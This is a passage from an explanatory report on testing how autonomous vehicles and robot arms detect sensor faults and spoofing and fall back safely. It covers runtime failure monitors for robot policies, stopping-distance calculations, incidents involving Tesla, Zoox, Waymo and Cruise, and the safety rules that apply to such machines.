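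Checks that compare camera and lidar data have a similar problem because working sensors often disagree. At night a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, and a simple check would reject the pedestrian as a false object. Yahia and colleagues suggest that such checks account for the conditions and each sensor's weaknesses. They also tried a thermal camera, which showed no heat difference where the lidar reported a false car. They demonstrated the method but gave no detection rates, and it may work less well when hot weather reduces the contrast between objects and the road.

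### A defensive test

A test of a vehicle's resistance to spoofing can combine simulation with a small number of physical trials:

1. The tester injects false data into a simulated sensor stream before any other software processes it. Each scene runs as a matched pair, with and without the false data. The tester searches for the most harmful places and moments as well as sampling them at random.
2. A few of the same cases follow at low speed on an isolated site, with a safety driver and no other road users. False signals must not reach receivers outside the site.
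3. The score measures what the vehicle does, including its deviation from the lane, its distance from real obstacles, unnecessary braking and collisions. A log of each stage shows where the system stopped the false signal or let it through.
4. The tester reports the share of attacks that the consistency checks detect, the delay before each alarm, and the number of false alarms per hour of clean driving. The clean drives include darkness, rain and reflective buildings, where the sensors may disagree without an attack.

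The test drives without spoofing have to be long. If a system raises no false alarms in 30 hours, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about one every ten hours.

Testers also have to change the attacks once the vehicle has a defence. ISD-SLAM responds to differences in speed and direction, so it is best suited to abrupt errors. A false position that drifts by 5 centimetres a second produces only a small difference in speed, yet the error reaches the 29 centimetres that matter on a local road in about six seconds. A test that repeats only the attacks used to tune the detector would not reveal this weakness.

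## How can a test show that a system falls back safely?

Detecting a faulty sensor helps only if the machine's response keeps risk low. One desirable response is graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually as faults accumulate instead of failing all at once. For example, a car with a blocked side camera might stop changing lanes but keep driving. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) describes a perception system that combines camera and lidar data and gives less weight to camera features it estimates to be unreliable. Sensor failures lowered its scene-labelling score by 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for an earlier method.

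When the remaining sensors no longer support the task, the machine needs to fall back safely to slower, limited or stopped operation. For cars, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard for levels of driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped condition. A person or the driving system brings the vehicle to this condition "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued", to reduce the risk of a crash. An earlier edition, cited in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), used only the words "a condition" and didn't specify that the vehicle had to stop.

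BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists typical reasons for ending a trip, such as a mechanical breakdown or a driver who ignores a request to take over. It adds that the form of the minimal risk condition depends heavily on where the system is designed to operate. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous. A car parked in a lay-by and a car standing in the fast lane are both stable and stopped, so a test that checks only for a stable stop would pass both.

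### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a live lane can no longer hit anything ahead, but the drivers behind may not react in time. Cutting a drone's power in flight makes it fall. It can hover instead, but hovering drains the battery and needs a position estimate, which the fault may have removed. A controlled descent is often better, though not over a crowd. A balancing robot falls over if its motors freeze, so it may have to kneel or sit before it can switch off. Even a robot arm bolted to a bench can drop a pan of hot oil if its emergency stop also releases the gripper.

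The tester has to decide before the first run which end states count as safe for this machine in this place, because a rule chosen after the results are in could make almost any stop look safe. For a delivery robot, a safe end state might be "stationary on the pavement, upright, with at least 1 metre of free width for pedestrians".

### Four outcomes instead of two

A test should divide runs into four outcomes, because a score based only on task success counts both a safe stop and a harmful collision as failures. The examples in the table come from a robot arm that loses its camera while putting a bowl on a plate.

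| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | The system reaches the goal without breaking a safety limit | The arm places the bowl using its second camera |
| Safe stop | The system ends the run itself, in one of the agreed safe states | The arm lowers the bowl to the table and holds still |
| Harmless failure | The system neither finishes nor reaches a safe state, but nothing suffers damage | The gripper closes on air until time runs out |
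| Harmful failure | A collision, fall, dropped load or excessive force occurs, even if the system also finishes the task | The arm sweeps a glass off the table |

A harmless failure deserves a worse score than a safe stop because its harmlessness is partly luck. A robot that moves aimlessly without hurting anyone could have injured someone standing closer.

Suppose a tester runs two robots through the same 100 faults:

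| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 60 | 60 |
| Safe stop | 35 | 5 |
| Harmless failure | 4 | 10 |
| Harmful failure | 1 | 25 |

Both robots succeed 60 percent of the time, but robot B does harm 25 times as often. The tester also needs runs without faults, because a robot that always stops immediately would never fail harmfully but would be useless.

To find out why a fallback failed, which the outcomes don't show, the tester injects each fault at a known moment and records when the alarm sounds and when the machine reaches a safe state.

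| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Missed faults | Share of injected faults that raise no alarm before a set deadline |
| False alarms | Alarms per hour of operation without a fault |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the fault to the alarm |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the start of the fault to the agreed end state |

The average detection delay covers only the faults that a monitor detects. A monitor that misses every difficult fault can therefore have a shorter average delay than one that detects those faults late, so a report should give both the average delay and the share of faults missed.

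### Stopping within the visible distance

The acceptable detection delay depends on speed. A vehicle at speed v that takes time t to detect a fault and then brakes at a constant rate a travels

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) takes 0.5 seconds to detect a fault, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop.

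Now suppose that fog or a weak lidar limits its view to 40 metres. If a stationary obstacle appears at that distance, the vehicle hits it at about 12.6 metres a second. To stop in time, its speed must not exceed

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2 × a × 40) = −2 + √324 = 16 metres a second

| Detection time | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Highest safe speed with a 40 m view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 52 m | 17.5 m/s |
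| 0.5 s | 60 m | 16.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 70 m | 14.3 m/s |
| 2 s | 90 m | 11.6 m/s |

The vehicle has to slow down when its view shortens, because waiting until an obstacle appears is too late. A test can check this at every moment by comparing the vehicle's speed with the highest safe speed for how far it can currently see. A car that drives into fog at 20 metres a second would fail this test even if it met no obstacle, but it would pass a test that counts only collisions.

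### A hundred false alarms for each fault

Real faults are rare, so even occasional false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a vehicle has one fault per 10,000 hours and its monitor raises one false alarm per 100 hours. The vehicle falls back unnecessarily about 100 times for each real fault, so only about 1 percent of the monitor's alarms are correct, even if it never misses a fault.

This may still be acceptable if the fallback is safe enough. Assume that half of all unhandled faults lead to a crash and that a sudden stop in traffic causes a crash 1 percent of the time. Without a monitor, the vehicle has 0.5 crashes per 10,000 hours. With the monitor, 101 stops cause about one crash, so the monitor doubles the risk. If the vehicle instead slows gently and rechecks its sensors, and this causes a crash only 0.1 percent of the time, the total falls to about 0.1 crashes per 10,000 hours.

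### What a runtime monitor measures

A runtime monitor calculates a score while the machine is working and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many monitors base the score on uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs or disagreement between sensors.

A monitor can estimate a policy's uncertainty by sampling several action chunks from the same observation and calculating how much they differ. A related method, called STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks. Large differences suggest that the policy is uncertain which movement to make. But these methods can miss a policy that makes the same mistake every time, such as closing its gripper beside the mug.

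One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to compare the outputs of two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on data from successful runs. The two then agree on familiar inputs and tend to disagree on others. An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure, since a policy may still work well with a new tablecloth. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore combines this disagreement with uncertainty about the actions and raises an alarm only when both are high.

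ISD-SLAM and MINT both rely on disagreement between sensors, ISD-SLAM when it compares lidar with inertial data and MINT when it rejects unreliable predicted images. Disagreement can't reveal a fault that affects both sources in the same way.

### SAFE and FAIL-Detect

Two projects from 2025 became common baselines for robot failure detectors. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that reads the VLA model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. A small additional network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns these activations into a failure score in less than a millisecond per step.

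The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50 percent. On tasks absent from its training, the better of the detector's two versions averaged 78.0 percent across four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 73.9 percent for the best competing method. On a real Franka arm, no method exceeded 64 percent on unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that scores were lower because the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

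*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs, so developers don't have to collect examples of every way a robot can fail. Xu and colleagues compared several scores, including the two-network method, on policies smaller than VLA models. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. The best scores averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on a real two-armed robot. A developer may get lower accuracy because they have to choose one score in advance.

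In one simulated test, a camera moved up 10 centimetres partway through the task, as if someone had bumped it. The thresholds set under normal conditions still worked well. On the real robot, which had to fold a towel, they often failed when the towel started out crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, and most scores flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene helped, but the developer must know about the change and collect those runs first.

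STAC was also slower, taking 1.45 seconds per step to generate and compare 256 predictions, while FAIL-Detect's main score took about 0.04 seconds. On average, STAC raised its alarm later than a successful robot would have finished the task.

Both projects set thresholds by conformal prediction, using the scores of earlier successful runs. If the developer accepts false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, the method calculates a limit for each moment of the task, and at least 95 percent of new successful runs should stay below these limits throughout. The guarantee depends on the new runs resembling the earlier ones. On unseen tasks, *SAFE* reported a false-alarm rate above the chosen one in three of five benchmarks. A tester therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate under the new conditions instead of relying on the chosen rate.

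### Detectors from 2026

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses π0.5's activations to estimate how much of the task remains. If a run has used half the usual time but an estimated 80 percent of the task is left, the robot is behind schedule by 0.3. A large enough lag raises an alarm. The method uses only successful runs for training, and the calculation takes about 26 microseconds.

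Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this method with others on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. Robometer is a separate vision-language model with four billion parameters that judges progress from video. The table shows the share of failures each method had detected by a given point in the run, with false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs.

| Detector | By 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end | Average time of detection |
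|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, original | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% | 67% |
| Robometer, extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

Even the best method missed almost a quarter of the failures, and none had detected more than 37 percent of them by halfway through the run. These times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long after a failure the alarm came. For example, an alarm 60 percent of the way through a run is prompt if the robot dropped the cup at 58 percent, but very late if it took the wrong cup at the beginning.

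The comparison on a real arm is less clear. For recognising failure at individual moments, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect's main score. But the six task results they list average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, which reverses the order. The probe scored only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, where a failure may be just a few spilled beans. Each task had 20 runs.

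In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) also try to identify what went wrong. Their method, MIND, splits the policy's activations into features and labels those that reliably accompany a specific fact, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". If the second feature is active without the first, the monitor can report that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

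In simulation with three VLA models, MIND's named features detected failures as well as the policy's full activations did. On π0.5, they had a ROC-AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations, and raised half as many false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues report that the features also helped detect and explain failures on a real robot. MIND doesn't help the robot recover, but the researchers expect its explanations to make a recovery method easier to design.

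These detectors all assess what has happened so far. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that predicts the consequences of a proposed action, so the monitor can warn before the robot carries it out.

### When an accurate alarm doesn't help

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether acting on an alarm improves the result. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO tasks and saved the complete state of the simulator and policy before each new action chunk. They then restarted from these saved states, for a total of 128,340 runs, either letting the policy continue or first having the robot freeze, put down anything it seemed to be holding and draw back.

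OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the perturbed tasks. Only 14 of these runs had a saved moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Adding the recovery movement raised the number to 34. In the 14 runs, the last such moment came at a median of step 44 out of 220. When the policy simply continued, each monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the cases where the two times could be compared. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, alarms at random times also came too late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures, so the monitors were late partly because the chance to recover ended so early.

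Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if every alarm makes it stop, reset and start again. They measured all costs in resets and valued a typical successful run at 0.1. If p is the share of runs that fail and d the share of failures that the monitor detects, stopping pays off only if the share of successful runs with a false alarm stays below

f = p / (1 − p) × d × S / F

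A monitor is useful only if it saves more by stopping failed runs early than it loses by interrupting successful ones. For OpenVLA-OFT, a monitor that checked whether the hand was still moving detected 87.9 percent of failures, on average at step 133. Stopping there saved 87 steps, or 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets. With 13.7 percent of runs failing, the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0 percent. Its actual rate was 7.25 percent, so the robot would have done better without the monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at only 2.0 to 3.3 percent, depending on the policy and the timing of the false alarms.

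This calculation counts only time and resets, and every failure in the experiment was a run that timed out. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and each correct alarm prevented that damage, S would rise to 1.09 and F to 1.40. The limit would then be about 11 percent, and the same monitor would be worth using. The result therefore shows that a detection rate alone can't establish a monitor's value, but it isn't a reason to reject monitors for dangerous machines.

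The experiment also shows that differences in run length can inflate detector scores. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the task succeeds but lets a failed run continue to the time limit, so a detector that merely counted steps achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. On only the early part of each run, the movement monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637. *SAFE* had avoided this problem on LIBERO by comparing all runs of a task at the same length.

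### A simple backup controller

A fallback can use a separate backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify, meaning they can prove how it behaves under stated conditions. A car's backup controller might only keep the lane and brake at 4 metres per second squared. The complex driving network controls the car in normal operation, and a switch hands control to the backup before the car reaches a state from which the backup could no longer stop in time. The switch doesn't need to detect why the network is driving badly. In the stopping example, if the handover takes half a second, the switch has to act while at least 60 metres of free road remain.

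The backup helps only under certain conditions:

- The switch acts early enough. At 50 metres, even a perfectly verified brake controller can't prevent the collision.
- The backup and the switch don't depend on the component that failed. If both read the free distance from the same faulty lidar, the backup may never take over.
- The assumptions behind the proof hold. If a slippery road halves the braking rate, the car needs 110 metres.
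- The backup can reach a safe state. Braking in the lane is simple to verify but may be unsafe in traffic, while pulling over to the hard shoulder requires working sensors and more complex software.

A simple backup is harder to specify for robot arms, because the right response depends on what the hand is touching. For example, the fixed recovery movement in *RESCUE* helped OpenVLA-OFT on the perturbed tasks, but in another test, which added random errors to the arm's movements, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

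*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses a learned safety monitor instead. The monitor estimates which actions keep the robot in a set of states from which it can always remain safe. When the policy proposes any other action, the monitor calculates a replacement that leads back to this set. It was trained on failures collected in a realistic digital copy of the scene, without risk to the robot. The monitor can handle more varied situations than a fixed script, but the protection depends on how accurately it has learned the boundary of the safe set.

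A tester can test a backup controller by making the main controller issue its worst possible command, such as full acceleration toward an obstacle, at different speeds and distances. Most runs should be close to the point where the backup takes over, because a small delay there can keep the car from stopping in time. Further runs should disable each sensor, computer and power supply that the two controllers share, since a proof about the braking software doesn't cover faults that stop the software from running.

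## What have road incidents shown, and what do safety rules require?

Investigators of road incidents have to work out from crash reports and vehicle logs what the system detected, when it did so and how it responded, because no one injected a fault at a known moment as in a test. They need to separate detection from response because a car that fails to detect smoke needs a different repair from one that detects a flood and drives into it.

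### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects in the United States, opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of the driver-assistance system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (FSD). The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the person killed was a pedestrian hit by a 2021 Model Y.

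FSD relies on cameras alone to see the road. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. The investigation concerns this software. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes with missing or late warnings in Tesla's responses. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The agency is reviewing six more recent incidents.

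FSD is a Level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it at all times and serve as its fallback. Tesla also says that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to Fox 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. But NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. Even an attentive driver who notices fog can't see whether the software still detects the car ahead.

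The letter asks Tesla for the time between successive steps, from when the fog or glare first appears to when FSD hands over control. Each delay lengthens the stopping distance, and if a human has to take over, the driver's reaction time adds to the delay. At 90 kilometres an hour, the car travels another 25 metres for every extra second.

How an alert looks and sounds can also affect how quickly the driver reacts. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of its effect on drivers, but has not concluded that the change made the system less safe.

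### Tesla's reply and the state of the investigation

Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

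Tesla has also said publicly that its direct photon counting technique eliminates the loss of performance in glare, and NHTSA has asked for the test results. If the technique gives the network sensor readings from earlier in image processing, it could preserve detail that later steps would discard. It couldn't make up for light that dust or fog kept from reaching the camera.

The agency also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. Any developer who raises an alarm threshold faces this trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. Answers to the letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for this question to 23 September. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation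 as still under way.

An NHTSA investigation does not mean that the agency has found a defect. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes the case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). For example, the agency closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles because the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

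The nine crashes are evidence of how the warnings can fail, but not of how often they do. To calculate a crash rate for the 3.2 million vehicles, NHTSA would need to know how far they had driven with FSD in glare, fog or dust. It has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

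### Zoox: smoke that the software may not detect

In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles on public roads. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so the automated system has to provide the fallback itself, although staff can assist remotely.

The recall followed an incident on 20 June. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an unoccupied robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and emergency crews placed cones across two of the three lanes. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. Nobody was injured.

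Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the vehicle entered the smoke because it failed to detect it. The hard braking suggests that the vehicle detected some hazard, but only after entering. Zoox left the form's cause field blank, so the filing doesn't establish whether the sensors failed to register the smoke or the software processed their readings incorrectly.

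Zoox first strengthened its measures to keep vehicles away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July to improve how they detect and respond to smoke. The filing gives no test results for the new software. Zoox reported that its review found no similar events, but with only 105 vehicles on the road, a rare fault may take a long time to recur. The week before the recall, the top US vehicle-safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

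### Waymo: a flood that the car detected

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,791 automated driving systems in May 2026 after an unoccupied vehicle drove into a flooded section of road on 20 April. The road had a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 kilometres an hour). The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued.

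A test that measured only detection would have given this car a pass. A test that measured only whether the car stopped would have failed it without showing why. Suppose two cars each meet 100 impassable floods and stop for 60 of them:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Floods detected | 98 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Stops after detection | 60 of 98 (61%) | 60 of 62 (97%) |
| Stops overall | 60% | 60% |

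Better sensors would barely help car A. Its developers need to change how it responds to a flood. Car B responds well to the floods it detects but misses too many.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted when and where its vehicles could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. This interim measure did not change how the vehicles detected or responded to flooding. It can reduce the risk immediately, but a vehicle may still meet a flood that the restrictions don't cover. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dated 11 May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

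Failures of detection and response can be hard to tell apart. In another recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its vehicles might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because the software might not recognise the zone or because it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. An observer on the roadside couldn't tell which failure had occurred without a log of what the software had recognised.

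### Cruise: a pullover that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. When it tried to pull over, it dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report to Cruise's board, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by pulling over and reaching a minimal risk condition. Leaving a live lane often reduces the risk of another crash, but here the car should have stayed put.

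According to Exponent, one of the car's side cameras captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her after the impact. The car therefore had sensor data that could have prevented the second movement, so more camera coverage alone would not have solved the problem.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would stay still after a collision like this one. In its recall filing, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test drives are very unlikely to reveal a fault that rare, so a tester has to create the situation on purpose, for instance by placing a dummy under a stationary car, and check whether the fallback is safe to begin.

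### What the rules require developers to test

In the United States, these systems did not have to pass a federal approval test before driving on public roads. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. This may change, as the agency aims to complete competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's current term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

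Rules elsewhere vary in how many tests they specify.

| Rule | Fault tests it prescribes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | A simulated fault in at least one unit | Most faults, and how to handle poor visibility |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving systems | No fixed list of sensor faults | The safety argument and much of the evidence for it |
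| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None | Faults, severity levels and pass marks |
| ISO 10218, for industrial robots | Checks of safety functions, such as stopping | Tests of a learned policy under bad sensor data |

UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 for cars that keep themselves in their lane at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. It applies on roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must brake to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre immediately.

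The regulation lists driving tests, such as encountering a stationary obstacle and reacting to a vehicle that cuts in. It also requires the approval authority to simulate a fault in at least one unit of the system and check the response. The authority does not test several simultaneous faults, although pairs of perturbations in LIBERO-Plus often did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

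The regulation requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range, such as poor visibility, and to compensate, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The manufacturer describes how the system does this and the authority assesses the description, but the regulation has no fixed fog or glare test with severity levels. The listed driving tests take place in conditions that allow the system to be active, so a car could pass all of them without encountering glare like that in the Tesla crashes.

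A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems, including robotaxis. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which adopts such rules, for a vote scheduled for June. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so on that schedule this one could not take effect before early 2027. The draft requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Authorities would audit the manufacturer, check its claims with track and road tests, and receive reports on the vehicles in use. This approach can cover hazards that are not on a fixed list, but only if the manufacturer or the auditor thinks of them.

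The EU AI Act is more general still. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside the system or in its surroundings. It gives "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this, and requires protection against attacks such as inputs designed to deceive a model. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Neither article specifies a test with a blurred camera, a time limit for detecting a fault or a minimum success rate.

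These duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 15 doesn't bind car manufacturers directly, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle-approval rules.

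ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the current standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, fences and nearby machines. The standard does not cover household robots or robots that provide services to people, which excludes many of the machines for which researchers are developing VLA models.

ISO 10218 prescribes more concrete checks than Article 15. Testers measure how long a robot takes to stop and how far it moves before stopping. Where the robot may touch people, they can also measure the force and pressure of contact. Safety functions such as the emergency stop must meet set reliability levels, and some must keep working despite any single fault. Engineers can test this by cutting a wire or creating a short circuit.

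These checks apply to the functions that limit what the robot can do, much like the simple backup controller for a car. If a camera is part of a safety function that detects people, these requirements cover its faults. If the camera only helps a VLA model find a mug, the standard doesn't require testing how the model behaves when the image goes dark. A robot that drops the mug whenever this happens could still meet the standard, provided that its safety functions keep the resulting risk to people low enough.

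## How should a robustness test be designed and scored?

Safety rules mostly let developers choose the faults, severity levels and pass marks. A hypothetical robot arm in a staff canteen illustrates these choices. It moves clean mugs from a tray to a shelf, using a side camera on a bracket and a second camera on its wrist.

### Conditions, faults and severity levels

The tester first writes down the conditions in which the arm has to work, which here are mugs of 200 to 500 grams, light of 100 to 800 lux and nobody within reach. The arm should finish its task within these limits, but outside them it only has to stop safely.

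The tester then chooses faults from maintenance logs and incident reports. The canteen's invented records might lead to this plan:

| Fault | Times a year | Recorded size | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side camera turned by a knock | 14 | 1 to 11 degrees | 2, 4, 8, 12 and 20 degrees |
| Images late on a busy network | 9 | 50 to 300 ms | 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 ms |
| Wrist camera drops out | 6 | 0.2 to 4 s | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 3 and 6 s |
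| Dim light after a lamp fails | 3 | 40 to 150 lux | 150, 100, 60, 40 and 20 lux |

Each range extends past the worst recorded case because one year of records probably doesn't include the worst that can happen. Records also omit faults that nobody noticed, so the tester adds worn gripper pads, weak grip force and heavier mugs, for a total of seven faults. Physical units let another laboratory repeat the test and let the canteen's staff compare a result with a light meter reading. The staff couldn't make that comparison if each level were defined by how many models fail it.

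### Running the trials

The tester prepares 100 starting arrangements of mugs and runs each one both without a fault and with each fault. A simulator can restore the same starting state and random seed, as Jiang and colleagues did for their camera tests. On a real table, a printed template helps the tester put the mugs back in nearly the same place. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared set-up, a shared operator or continuous operation can make robot trials resemble one another. Mixing runs with and without faults in random order helps ensure that a motor warming up during the day doesn't affect only one group.

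A robustness test should start faults at different points in a task. Some faults, such as a camera knocked out of place overnight, are present from the first step, but many begin later. If every fault starts at the first step, an arm that loses its cameras may never pick up a mug, so the test can't show whether it would drop one. The canteen tests therefore start some faults before the grasp, some while the arm is carrying the mug and some just before it lets go. The start time also affects the results, since later camera losses usually did less damage in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

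A test has to keep recording after the fault ends, because the damage may appear later. *FailSafe* (2025) injects wrong movements, wrong rotations and pauses at chosen stages of simulated tasks, and includes cases where the task fails several steps after the error. If the arm grips a mug off-centre, for instance, the mug may not slip until it is over the shelf.

Each run then receives one of the four outcomes, from safe completion to harmful failure. To assign these consistently, testers need a physical definition of harm. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) count a collision if the robot moves an object other than its target by more than 1 centimetre, turns it by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or presses on furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons. They chose the object thresholds by experiment, and a shelf of full wine glasses might need stricter ones.

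Li and colleagues report the success rate, the collision rate and the share of runs that succeed without a collision. The third figure has to be counted separately because it can't be calculated from the other two. If 70 of 100 runs succeed and 30 involve a collision, anywhere from 40 to 70 runs could be collision-free successes.

### Does the test measure the policy?

A perturbation can make a task impossible, and then we learn nothing about the policy when it fails. *LIBERO-RIG* checks for this in several ways. For the fault that rotates every command, it replays human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added. These succeeded at 93 to 107 percent of their usual rate (values above 100 are due to sampling noise), so a controller that knows about the fault can still do the task.

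The benchmark used a scripted controller to check whether test cases that changed the control rate, the robot's base or the table height were solvable. The controller followed the demonstrated path while continually checking the arm's position. It was too weak to confirm that 30 of the cases were solvable, but at least one model did reasonably well in 29 of them, and four models had 20 successes between them in the other. Excluding the 30 cases would have slightly raised the average scores of four models and reversed the order of π0 and π0.5 on table height, so the benchmark keeps all 30.

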